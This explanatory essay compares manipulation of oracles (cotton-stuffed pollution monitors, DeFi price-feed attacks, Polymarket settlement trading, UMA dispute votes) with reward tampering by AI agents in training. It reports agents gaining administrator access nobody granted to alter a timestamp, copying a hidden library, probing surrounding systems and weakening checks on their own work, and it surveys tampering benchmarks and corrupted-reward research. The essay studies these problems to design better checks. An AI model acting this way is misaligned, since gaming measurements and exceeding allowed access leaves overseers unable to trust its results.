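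Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that the bureau's director told the court he was under "immense pressure" because officials' performance reviews depended on pollution readings. This is closer to an agent's position in training than the Paris case is, because the Xi'an officials were judged on the measurement rather than betting on it, and altering the instrument was easier than cleaning the air. The article also mentions officials in another city, Hanzhong, who sprayed water around their monitors, so that the instruments correctly measured unusually clean air.

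The Chang'an station sent its readings to a national centre every hour. The centre published them live, and the environment ministry used them to rank 74 cities. According to a case brief on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the station's figure for PM10, a class of airborne particles, fell from 361 to 213 between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, while the average at neighbouring stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's figure rose from 188 to 426 in an hour, while the others barely changed. The centre's staff noticed the low figures during an audit and uncovered the interference.

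In June 2017 the court jailed five people from Chang'an for between 15 and 22 months. Two officials from another district, Yanliang, received 17 and 19 months for similar tampering. The Chang'an defendants were convicted of disrupting a computer information system for blocking the flow of air to a sampler. The court reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of the system, which seems right, because everything the computers did afterwards depended on it. Caixin also reported that officials used a password to alter data, so some of the false figures may have had a different cause. The case brief describes only the cotton and the deletion of surveillance footage.

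China also changed who looks after such monitors. *Strategic capture* (2025) describes a 2016 reform that put the work out to tender among large equipment suppliers, with six firms due to receive two contracts each. A local government could still try to influence a supplier by offering it other business.

### How several sensors tolerate a bad one

Officials and forecasters could recognise the false readings in both cities because other stations were measuring nearly the same thing. A network can make this comparison automatically. Suppose five stations read 12.0, 12.1, 12.3, 12.4 and 18.0°C, and somebody has warmed the last one. The mean is 13.36°C, about a degree too high. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 12.3°C. If the bad station read 180°C, the mean would rise to 45.76°C and the median would not change.

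The median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half of the reports are bad. With five stations, that allows two bad ones, but an attacker who controls three can choose the median. An attacker who controls exactly half can also move it out of the honest range. For example, if two honest stations report 12.0°C and 12.1°C and two bad ones report 18.0°C, the median is 15.05°C, halfway between the two middle values, and the attacker can raise it as far as they like.

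Even a median within the honest range can lead to the wrong payment. In the five-station example, the bad station can't push the median above 12.3°C, but it could pull it down to 12.1°C by reading very low. If a contract pays at 12.2°C, that one station's reading determines whether it pays. The median limits the size of the error, which is good enough for a forecast, but when the true value is near the threshold, a small error can reverse the outcome of a contract or a pass-or-fail reward.

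Taking the median also requires every machine to use the same list of readings. In a network with no central computer, a faulty machine can send 12 to one neighbour and 18 to another. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. In the early 1980s, Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that, without signed messages, the machines can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of them are faulty.

One faulty computer can keep a group of three from agreeing on a reading. If computer A sends 12 to B and 18 to C, and B forwards its 12 to C, then C cannot tell whether A sent different numbers or B changed the number. With a fourth computer, the working ones can outvote a single faulty one. Five computers relaying thermometer readings can therefore tolerate only one faulty computer, even though five thermometers can tolerate two bad readings.

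None of this helps if every computer relays the reading of the same thermometer. Other stations had the readings that exposed the spike, but Polymarket's contract paid out based only on the airport's figure.

Using one station made sense because a bet on the temperature at an airport depends on that airport's temperature, and the median of five places is a slightly different quantity. The neighbouring stations are probably more useful for detecting a suspect reading than for replacing it. A contract could pay on the airport's reading but hold the money back if that reading differs too much from the others, in which case somebody would have to decide what the temperature really was.

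### Proving where a reading came from

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. Ordinary websites don't usually sign their pages in a form that a smart contract can check, so researchers have built systems to make such checks possible.

Town Crier (2016) runs the oracle's program in a protected part of a processor. The program fetches a web page and signs the result, and even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to alter it on the way. DECO, a later system by some of the same researchers, needs no special hardware. The user and the oracle share control of the keys for the user's encrypted connection to a website, so the user can't forge the website's replies. The user can then prove a single fact from those replies, such as a minimum bank balance, without revealing the rest.

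Like Oraclize's authenticity proofs, both systems establish where the data came from, which prevents a bribed or careless attester from changing the number. But in Paris, either system would have proved only that the published reading was 21.9°C, which nobody disputes. Signing the data inside the thermometer would leave fewer places to alter it, but the thermometer would still sign whatever temperature its sensor reached.

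SAURON's check on citations has the same limit. It can confirm that a bank record shows $250, but not that the record is right.

### The diamond in the vault

An agent in training may be able to alter the instruments that measure its work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of an AI that operates a vault's machinery to guard a diamond, while people judge the outcome from a camera. A plan that stops a thief looks good on camera, but so does one that loses the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. *Some hacky ELK ideas* focuses on one version of this problem, how to tell whether there is a screen in front of the camera.

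An AI that can accurately predict the camera's footage may well have learned to represent whether the screen is there, but getting it to report this is difficult. Suppose people train it to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" on cases they can check. In those cases, the true answer is also what a person watching the camera would believe, so a model that learns to answer truthfully would get the same score as one that learns to predict people's beliefs. Their answers would differ only when the footage was misleading, and the training data contains no such cases.

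*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into four data sets. In one, each example is a short program about a vault that starts with a diamond inside. A "protector" and a "robber" each alter the vault, and three measurements then report the shine, hardness and description of its contents. Sometimes all three indicate a diamond when there isn't one. A detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones. It can learn from simple examples without tampering and from a larger mixed set whose true answers are withheld.

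Another data set consists of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. An auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In the fake successes, all three checks suggest that the money is there when it isn't, often because the AI has planned to deceive the auditor. Using three measurements therefore offers little protection if one agent can tamper with all of them.

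To detect tampering, one team trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, because a partly failed attempt at tampering can leave such a mismatch. The team then applied the classifier to cases where every measurement looked good. This extends the comparison between neighbouring stations to cases where tampering has affected all of them.

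The method beat simple baselines on three of the four data sets. On the stories, it did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. So the model's activations contained the necessary information, but the method did not extract all of it. On the remaining data set, the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct. This task is the closest of the four to a problem that developers commonly face, and none of the new methods helped with it.

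These experiments used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers created the tampering themselves. Real examples are now easier to find. In Transluce's transcripts, for instance, coding agents weakened the checks on their own work.

### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to do the right thing even when its reward might be wrong. In their model, each situation, or state, has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may differ. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

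Their main negative result is that no agent can reliably do well if the corruption can take any form. For every world, there is a mirror image in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, but the corruption also changes so that the agent sees the same numbers. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns 7 points over ten steps in one of them, it earns 3 in the other. The robot might leave the shower and bake cakes, but it can't rule out that the shower reward was real and the cake reward was corrupt.

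Regret is the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour. The formal result is that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. But this result allows for any corruption, including one that consistently inverts everything, and real sensors rarely fail that way.

Everitt and colleagues therefore also assumed that the designers guarantee some states are safe and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. Even with these limits, a standard agent and one that tries to infer the true reward can both do almost as badly as possible, because each state provides evidence only about itself. If the shower shows a reward of 1, the agent never sees a reading from another state that contradicts it.

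The agent can do better if it can learn about one state while it is in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, a supervisor in a secure laboratory could evaluate a description of the robot in the shower. They prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if every state is observable from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most one state is corrupt, three observers are enough because at least two of them will be right. A median is reliable under the same majority condition.

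The proof assumes that all uncorrupted observations agree exactly and that the agent can travel between any two states. It also assumes a limit on how many states are corrupt, which is hard to justify when the agent causes the corruption, because an agent that can alter one record may be able to alter many others in the same way. The proof's bound on the learning time grows exponentially with the time needed to travel between states, so the proof shows that learning is possible but does not provide a practical method.

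In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more practical method called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. Training then changes the probability of the scored action.

Suppose an agent works honestly half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor would score honest work 0.8 and tampering 0, but whenever the agent tampers, every score is changed to 1. In ordinary training, tampering receives 1 and honest work receives 0.8, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, tampering receives an average score of 0.5, because the agent is tampering only half the time when it asks for a score. Honest work receives an average of 0.9, so training favours it.

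Uesato and colleagues found that the method worked in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible. It works less well when tampering is common. If the agent in this example tampers 99% of the time, the two averages are 0.990 and 0.998, and ordinary noise could hide the difference. The method also fails if the corrupted channel gives high scores specifically to tampering.

Long tasks raise another difficulty, because the supervisor has to judge an action that the agent may not carry out. It is fairly easy to judge a proposed edit to a test file, but much harder to say whether the 140th click in a travel booking is a good idea.

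### Independent measurements of an agent's work

Neighbouring thermometers are useful because they respond to the same weather, and warming one doesn't warm the others. Similarly, the result of a check on an agent should depend on whether the agent succeeded, and the agent shouldn't be able to change that result in any other way.

To verify that an agent booked a flight correctly, a laboratory could check the confirmation email, the airline's reservation record and the card statement. The email is weak evidence if the agent can write to the mailbox. The airline and the card company keep separate records, so faking both would be harder. But the two records would still agree if the agent had booked the wrong week.

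Independent checks are often easier to arrange for software. The laboratory can copy the finished code to a clean machine and run tests that the agent has never been able to read or edit, so changes the agent made to its original machine can't affect the result. The tests may still miss a bug, but the laboratory can write more of them. Imitation websites, like those Microsoft built for *Fara-1.5*, offer a similar advantage if the agent can reach the database only through the website.

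Many other long tasks have no obvious second instrument. If an agent writes a business plan, nobody will know for months whether it works. Several judge models that all read the same document aren't independent instruments. A log kept by the software around the agent is better evidence of what the agent did, as long as the agent can't edit it, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the plan is any good.

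Some independent measurements are too expensive to use on every attempt but can still be useful on a random sample. Suppose one in fifty of the bookings that a verifier passes is fake, and the laboratory phones the airline to check a random sample of 200. The chance that the sample contains no fakes is under 2%.

As with monitors that read an agent's reasoning, the laboratory should keep the results of those calls out of the reward. Even then, if the laboratory repeatedly discards training runs that fail the phone check, it may select an agent whose failures the airline's staff can't detect.

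## Price feeds and manipulated quantities

When the Hanzhong officials sprayed water around their pollution monitors, the readings were correct but no longer represented the air in the rest of the city. Many of the largest losses involving oracles happen in a similar way, when an oracle correctly reports a manipulated price. For example, someone buys enough of a little-traded token to triple its price, the oracle reports the tripled price, and a smart contract lends far more against the token than anyone could sell it for.

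Price manipulation differs from measurement tampering, and different defences work against it. Inspecting an instrument or comparing it with others nearby can expose tampering, but a manipulated price contains no error to find, because people did trade at it. The contract goes wrong because it treats the price as a measure of something else, usually what a lender would get for the asset if the borrower defaulted.

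### How a price feed works

The simplest price oracle copies the latest price from one exchange. A decentralised feed combines prices from many sources in several steps. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes the feed run by Chainlink, an oracle network that supplies the prices for Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin bets. Several data companies each compute an average price across the exchanges they cover, giving larger trades more weight. Independent operators each collect these averages and take the median. The network then publishes the median of the operators' results.

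As with the weather stations, a minority of faulty or dishonest reporters can't push either median outside the range of the honest answers.

Writing to a blockchain costs money, so a standard feed updates only when the price has moved by a set amount, such as 0.5%, or a set time has passed, such as an hour. Between updates, contracts rely on a slightly old price. That price is unsuitable for a bet that ends at an exact second, so Polymarket's short bets use a faster service that supplies a price on request.

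A feed can also average over time. A time-weighted average multiplies each price by how long it lasted, adds up the results and divides by the total time. If Bitcoin trades at $100,000 for 50 seconds and then at $100,060 for 10 seconds, the latest price is $100,060 but the one-minute average is only $100,010. The drawback is that the average also lags behind real price changes. If a token loses a third of its value in a minute, an hourly average hardly changes at first, and a lender using it keeps accepting the token at close to its old price.

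### Honest operators reading a thin market

Taking the median of many reports doesn't protect against a manipulated price that everyone reads correctly. Suppose 21 honest operators report on a token that trades mainly on one small exchange, and somebody pushes its price there from $1 to $3. All 21 will report $3, and adding more honest operators won't change that. The protection has to come from how much money it takes to move the market price, which depends on how many people are ready to sell near the current price.

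Adding exchanges to a price feed helps, but less than adding stations to a weather feed. Buying on one exchange also raises the price on the others, because traders buy wherever the asset is cheaper and sell wherever it is more expensive. Dai and colleagues found that the Bitcoin price on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, typically differed by about 0.025% from Chainlink's combined price. That is $25 on a Bitcoin worth $100,000, so a large enough purchase on Binance alone can shift the combined price. Weighting by volume adds another weakness, because a manipulator's own trades count towards the volume.

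### Loans against inflated prices

bZx, a lending and trading service on the Ethereum blockchain, suffered two attacks within days in February 2020 and lost nearly $1 million. In one, the attacker moved the price of a token that represents Bitcoin. In the other, it was sUSD, a token designed to be worth $1, whose price more than doubled on the exchanges that bZx consulted. bZx then adopted Chainlink's feeds, which draw on a wider set of markets.

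In October 2020 someone repeatedly shifted the relative prices of two dollar-linked tokens in a trading pool that Harvest Finance, an investment service, used to value its customers' deposits. Harvest put the loss at $33.8 million. It already blocked deposits when the pool's price differed from the expected price by more than 3%, but the shifts stayed below that limit. Afterwards Harvest proposed a tighter limit, an outside price feed and a delay between a customer's request and the deposit.

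The attackers in both cases used flash loans, which need no collateral because the whole blockchain transaction is cancelled if the borrower doesn't repay within it. Flash loans let people with little money of their own move a price briefly. Averaging the price over several minutes is a good defence against them, because the loan has to be repaid before the average has had time to change.

Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform, lost about $110 million in October 2022 without a flash loan. The manipulated quantity was the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, alleged in a January 2023 complaint that the trader Avraham Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three exchanges that supplied the oracle's price. The price rose about thirteenfold in half an hour. Eisenberg held contracts that gained value with MNGO and used them as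 collateral to withdraw other people's cryptocurrency. Using three exchanges gave little protection because MNGO was thinly traded on each of them. Mango said that its oracle providers were not at fault and that price reporting had worked as it should.

Eisenberg returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved. Mango's next version kept a second, slower-moving price for each asset and used the lower of the two to set each customer's borrowing limit. A sudden rise then adds little to the limit, while a sudden fall lowers it at once. This avoids much of the delay that makes a simple average dangerous for lenders.

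### Fraud or permitted use of the rules

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, a ruling that did not address whether the conduct was legal. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to prosecute him again on those charges. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for lack of evidence that he had made false representations to Mango.

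Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. They filed their arguments on 22 December 2025, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg was serving a four-year sentence for a separate offence at the time.

Eisenberg argued in his defence that he had used a "successful and legal trading strategy". Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. Prosecutors had argued that by using this function Eisenberg gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

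In their appeal, prosecutors argued that borrowing ordinarily implies repaying, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They added that fraud doesn't require a written contract. They also compared Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people controlled Mango's program and paused it after the loss.

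The two sides disagree most sharply about what the price meant. It was accurate if it meant only what buyers were paying at that moment, but badly misleading if it represented the collateral's worth as security, in which case the person who had moved it was well placed to know. The defence also seems stronger for the withdrawals than for the purchases of MNGO, which took place on other exchanges. According to the law firm WilmerHale's commentary *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court did not treat what Mango's code allowed as relevant to trades on other platforms, and judged those trades by their effect on the wider market.

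Other defendants have nevertheless cited the acquittal. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing in another cryptocurrency fraud case, where a defence lawyer referred to the acquittal while arguing that his client's proposed transactions contained no promise about the order in which they would run.

US law also addresses manipulation through the design of contracts. Dai and colleagues point out that a regulated exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This rule puts the burden on whoever designs the contract and requires no proof of what a trader intended.

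### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price at the end of the five minutes is at least as high as at the start. Traders can move that price by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds, whereas they can't easily change who wins an election they have bet on. Earlier research gave fairly little cause for concern about manipulation in prediction markets, because the effects of attempts to distort a market's odds usually faded quickly, but with this contract traders can change the outcome as well as the odds.

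Dai and Jia, at Stanford, and Yu, at Singapore Management University, posted their study at the end of June 2026 and revised it in November. They combined more than 60 million Polymarket trades with Binance's records of Bitcoin trading from July 2025 to early April 2026. Because the five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026, they could compare the final ten seconds of each five-minute period before and after the launch.

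After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in those ten seconds was 50% larger and price movements were 15% larger, measured against the earlier part of the same period and against the months before any such contract. The jump in trading was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods when the bet was still close to even and a small price movement could decide it. In those periods, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds. If the traders had been acting on real news about Bitcoin, the price should mostly have stayed at its new level.

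The team then labelled the tenth of periods with the most lopsided late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When late trading in these periods went against a side whose market-implied chance of winning was at least 90%, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other periods. Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

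The evidence from Bitcoin trading is stronger than the profit figures. The team chose the 821 wallets partly because each had made at least $2,000 in the manipulated periods. Among 243,000 wallets, some would pass that test by luck, and lucky wallets would also tend to break even elsewhere. The Binance records give each trade's price, size and direction but not the trader, so the team can't link a winning wallet to a Bitcoin purchase. The profit figures also exclude exchange fees and the cost of moving the price.

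Hedging, rather than manipulation, may explain some of the late trading in close contests, but it is a poor explanation for the overturned favourites. A market maker who has sold many bets that Bitcoin will rise might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. A bet that is 95% certain barely responds to small changes in the Bitcoin price, so it leaves little risk to offset, yet late trading overturned a third of such bets when it went against the favourite. Market makers also built up their exposure throughout the five minutes, while the matching Bitcoin purchases came in one burst at the end.

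### Longer bets and averaged prices

Dai and colleagues propose a longer contract or an averaged final price. Polymarket already had a fifteen-minute contract with the same settlement rule. The launch of that contract raised the late imbalance on Binance by only about 7%, and there was no detectable effect on the price and no reversal.

Their model of the market gives a reason. Each ordinary trade adds one to a running tally if it is a purchase and subtracts one if it is a sale. After an even number of trades, a manipulator's last purchase can change the result only if the tally is exactly level. Suppose a share π of the trades comes from people who know which way the asset's true value lies, and the rest are random. The chance of a level tally after *n* trades is then

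C(*n*, *n*/2) × [(1 − π²)/4]^(*n*/2),

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to order equal numbers of purchases and sales. If π is 0.2, the chance is 48% after two trades and about 1% after 100. A longer contract therefore produces fewer close finishes, although it does nothing to protect the ones that still occur.

On 7 August 2026, Polymarket stopped using a single price for the five-minute contract, and from 14 August it used the average over 60 seconds. Pushing the price for only the final ten seconds now has a sixth of its former effect.

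| | February–April, single price | May–August, single price | August–October, 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trading imbalance in the final ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Extra price movement in the final ten seconds | 15% | 7% | None detectable |
| Favourites rated 90% or more that lost after strong late trading against them | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| The same favourites in other periods | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

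Part of this improvement is mechanical, because averaging dilutes honest late trades as much as manipulative ones. The fall in profits is also less informative than it looks. The 921 wallets studied had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods before the switch and made $8,000 afterwards, but they were chosen for their past winnings, and wallets chosen that way tend to do worse later even if the rules stay the same.

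The change in the traders' behaviour on Binance is more persuasive. Before the switch, the late surge was about 3.3 times as large in close contests as in others. Afterwards, the team detected no difference and found little sign that manipulators had spread their trading across the whole minute. Most of them seem to have stopped because moving the price no longer paid.

### Two shortcuts that earned a reward

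An agent in training can likewise produce the desired measurement without doing what it was meant to indicate. OpenAI gave two examples in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, after reviewing how it had trained the models involved.

In the first, an agent had to write a post on a social media site running on a test computer, and the post's "updated" time had to be noon on a particular date. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator access that nobody had meant to give it, changed the time and received a positive reward. This is close to measurement tampering, since a timestamp normally records when something happened, but the task required a certain timestamp and the post did have it.

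In the second, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward for the match. The check measured the match correctly, but copying the library provided no evidence that the agent could work out how a program behaves and write its own version, which the match was meant to show.

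OpenAI says that the rewards reinforced these behaviours. It reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that agents in one of those runs increasingly probed the systems around them. This is consistent with the agents having learned the habit from the rewards, but they were also becoming more capable, which may explain part of the increase.

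OpenAI faces a question similar to the one argued over Mango. It acknowledges that the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts is hard to draw during training, because people often want a capable agent to take shortcuts. A laboratory still has an easier decision than a court, because it can refuse to reward a method it doesn't want repeated without establishing that the agent deceived anyone. But it first has to notice the method, and checking the finished result may not reveal it.

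### Longer and broader checks on agents

Averaging works for Bitcoin because anyone who holds the price up for 60 seconds has to keep buying from traders who are happy to sell at the inflated price. But an altered timestamp stays altered without further effort, so a checker that read it once a second for an hour would get the same answer every time.

A longer measurement is more useful when other people respond to the agent's work. Suppose a company rewards an agent for clearing a queue of customer complaints, and the agent closes all of them unread. The queue is empty that evening, but many customers will reopen their complaints within a week. A reward for complaints that stay closed for seven days would be much harder to earn this way. Like the reversal in the Bitcoin price, the reopened complaints show that the earlier figure depended on pressure at the moment of measurement. However,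 each score now takes a week, so a laboratory might follow up only a sample of attempts, as with the phone calls to the airline.

Giving the agent itself more time could make matters worse. During the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents became more likely to use methods that weren't permitted as tasks got harder and as the agents reasoned for longer. In a market, a longer contract brings in more trading by other people, so any one person's attempt at manipulation is less likely to matter. On most agent tasks nobody else is acting, so the extra time mainly gives the agent more attempts.

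Broader measurement can also backfire. Suppose an honest version of the library gives the right output for 99.9% of inputs, and the reward requires every test to pass. The honest version has a 90% chance of passing 100 independent tests (0.999¹⁰⁰) but only a 37% chance of passing 1,000, while the copied program passes them all either way. More tests of the same kind increase the advantage of copying, even though adding them is a sensible way to catch ordinary bugs.

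The laboratory would get better evidence by comparing the submission with the hidden program and investigating any near-identical match, though short functions often have only one natural solution and would raise false alarms. It could also run the hidden program on a separate machine that accepts inputs and returns outputs but gives the agent no other access. If that separation holds, matching outputs are again good evidence of the intended skill.

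Separation makes the number hard to change except in the way the designers intended, much as a large market does in finance. For example, Nasdaq's binary options on a share index, which US regulators approved in April 2026, settle on prices from the exchange's closing auction. The auction combines many people's orders, so moving its result takes far more money than moving the price of a single late trade.

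The timestamp task needs a different repair. The agent had no permitted way to set the time, so a more secure system would have made the task impossible. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but can't easily ensure, at the scale of its training runs, that every task is solvable as intended. When a task like this is impossible, the useful behaviour is to report that the time can't be set, but a checker that tests only the timestamp gives that report a score of zero.

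## Bonds, disputes and votes

A thermometer or price feed can't establish whether two governments have reached an agreement, so someone has to compare the evidence with the wording of the question and decide. Kalshi's staff do this. Polymarket relies on outsiders who stake money on their answers, and on a vote if they keep disagreeing. Both steps run through UMA, the project behind Polymarket's optimistic oracle, and UMA's token holders cast the votes.

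### From proposal to vote

When the outcome of a question seems clear, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, usually $750, according to Polymarket's documentation. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out on the proposed answer, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer loses the whole bond if the answer is wrong or was proposed too early.

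The first dispute only starts a second round, with a new proposal and another chance to object. A second dispute sends the market to UMA's voters. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review, the voters also rule on the first dispute, but that ruling doesn't affect the market. With the extra round, one careless dispute needn't delay a payout for days.

Before the vote, people argue over the evidence for a day or two in UMA's channels on the chat service Discord. Token holders must lock up tokens as a stake to vote, and each vote counts in proportion to its stake. Under UMA's rules, voters have 24 hours to submit a hash of their vote, a scrambled code that nobody else can turn back into the vote. They then have 24 hours to reveal their votes, which the program checks against the hashes. A market that goes through every step takes four to six days to settle.

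According to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's documentation for its voting system, a vote produces a result only if at least 5 million tokens take part and at least 65% of all staked tokens back the same answer. A vote that misses either condition moves to the next round. When UMA launched this version of the system in 2023, a question could be deleted after four such moves.

Under the launch rules, voters also lost 0.1% of their stake each time they missed a vote or voted differently from the final result, so a voter with 10,000 tokens lost 10. Those tokens went to the voters who had matched the result. If 80% of the stake matched it, a matching voter with 10,000 tokens gained 2.5. UMA chose the rate so that somebody who missed every vote would lose about as much as they earned from staking. That is enough to discourage neglect, but it is much smaller than what a voter with a large bet on the market could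 win.

The bonds also discourage people who are unsure from disputing an answer. Suppose a successful disputer gains half of the proposer's bond, $375, and an unsuccessful one loses $750. Disputing then pays only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. Somebody who thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer is wrong will not dispute it, unless they also have a bet on the market, and the oracle will have no record of their doubt.

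### Who may propose an answer

Most Polymarket markets now accept proposals only from an approved list of proposers, according to a community handbook, Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket's documentation says that anyone can propose. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. The restriction relies on a modified oracle that Poettcker (2025) proposed in *UMIP-189* in July 2025 and that Polymarket would manage. UMA's token holders approved it on 6 August, as The Block reported in *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

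UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires proposers to have made at least five proposals in the past six months, with an accuracy above 95%, to join the list. Newcomers can build a record on the markets that remain open to everyone. Risk Labs, which manages the list, updates it monthly and can depart from these guidelines.

The list grew from 37 addresses in September 2025 to 177 by November, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August. UMA was assessing its own change, and the mix of questions may have differed between the two periods, but a different mix alone is unlikely to explain such large falls. Requiring a track record seems to screen out careless proposers better than requiring a $750 bond did. The list does not restrict the voters, who make the final decision in a dispute.

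### Why voters might choose the truth

Two people who have to meet in a city, but can't talk beforehand, will often both go to the main railway station. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such cases, and an answer that people pick because they expect others to pick it is now called a Schelling point, or focal point. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* applies the idea to voting and holds that "the most likely consensus of non-colluding participants is the truth". The argument needs four premises:

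1. A voter does better by matching the final result than by missing it.
2. Voters can't see or arrange one another's votes.
3. The true answer is the one that voters most expect others to pick.
4. No voter has a larger reason, outside the vote, to want a different answer.

The penalties are barely enough to make premise 1 true. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that some questions take far more work to check than others, but UMA's penalty for missing a vote doesn't depend on the work involved. A voter who stands to lose 10 tokens may not spend an afternoon reading legal documents when it is easier to copy someone who seems well informed.

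The hidden ballots support premise 2, but voters discuss disputes in public before voting, and a large holder can announce a position there. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026), in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, warn that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early. Premise 4 fails whenever a voter has a big enough bet on the market, and whether that voter would profit from buying extra votes depends on what the votes cost.

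The argument depends most on premise 3, and the main objection is to that premise. Rahman and colleagues compare the vote to a Keynesian beauty contest. John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will choose. UMA's voters have the same incentive, because the system pays them for agreeing with the majority.

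Suppose a voter gains *G* for matching the result and loses *L* for missing it, and let *q* be the voter's estimate of the chance that Yes wins. Voting Yes has an expected value of *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*, and voting No has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, so Yes is the better vote whenever *q* is above one-half. The voter's opinion about what happened affects this choice only if it changes *q*.

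Suppose a voter with 10,000 tokens is 90% sure that the true answer is Yes but thinks No has a 70% chance of winning. With the gain of 2.5 tokens and the loss of 10 from the earlier example, the voter would lose an average of 6.25 tokens by voting Yes and 1.25 by voting No. If enough voters reason like this, No wins, and the people who voted for what they believed pay the penalties.

The objection is right about the incentive, but it matters little in practice when the question is easy. If a football match ended 2–1, a voter would need a special reason to expect others to answer differently. The objection matters much more when the evidence or the wording is unclear, because the truth no longer stands out from the other answers and voters need something else to coordinate on.

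Past rulings can fill that gap. Polymarket Guide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* describes many disputes caused by an expectation, not stated in the market rules, that proposers will wait for data to become final. Experienced voters know this precedent, but newcomers often learn it by losing a dispute. Polymarket can also publish a clarification after trading has begun, and in 2025 UMA began showing these to voters on the voting page. A clarification gives everyone an obvious answer to converge on, but it also means that Polymarket has largely decided the question and the voters are confirming its decision.

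### What the voting records show

Few proposals reach a vote. Kota (2026) reports in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that about 1.5% are disputed, close to the 1% in Nechepurenko's count. A low dispute rate doesn't prove that the undisputed answers are right. It is fairly reassuring on a large market, because a trader about to lose $10,000 to a false answer has good reason to risk $750 disputing it. If the losers could recover only $200 between them, an error might go through because disputing it isn't worthwhile.

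Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 records of UMA votes from before June 2026. The voters decided "too early" in 1,792 of them (54%), Yes in 823, No in 640 and "unknown" in 68. "Too early" means that somebody answered before the question was ready, even if the same answer would later have been correct. Liu and colleagues treat these as harmless errors of timing. Most of them probably were, since the first proposer to answer earns the reward and so has a reason to hurry.

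The records can't show how often the voters were right, because the winning vote is the official answer. To measure accuracy, someone outside the system would have to answer each question too.

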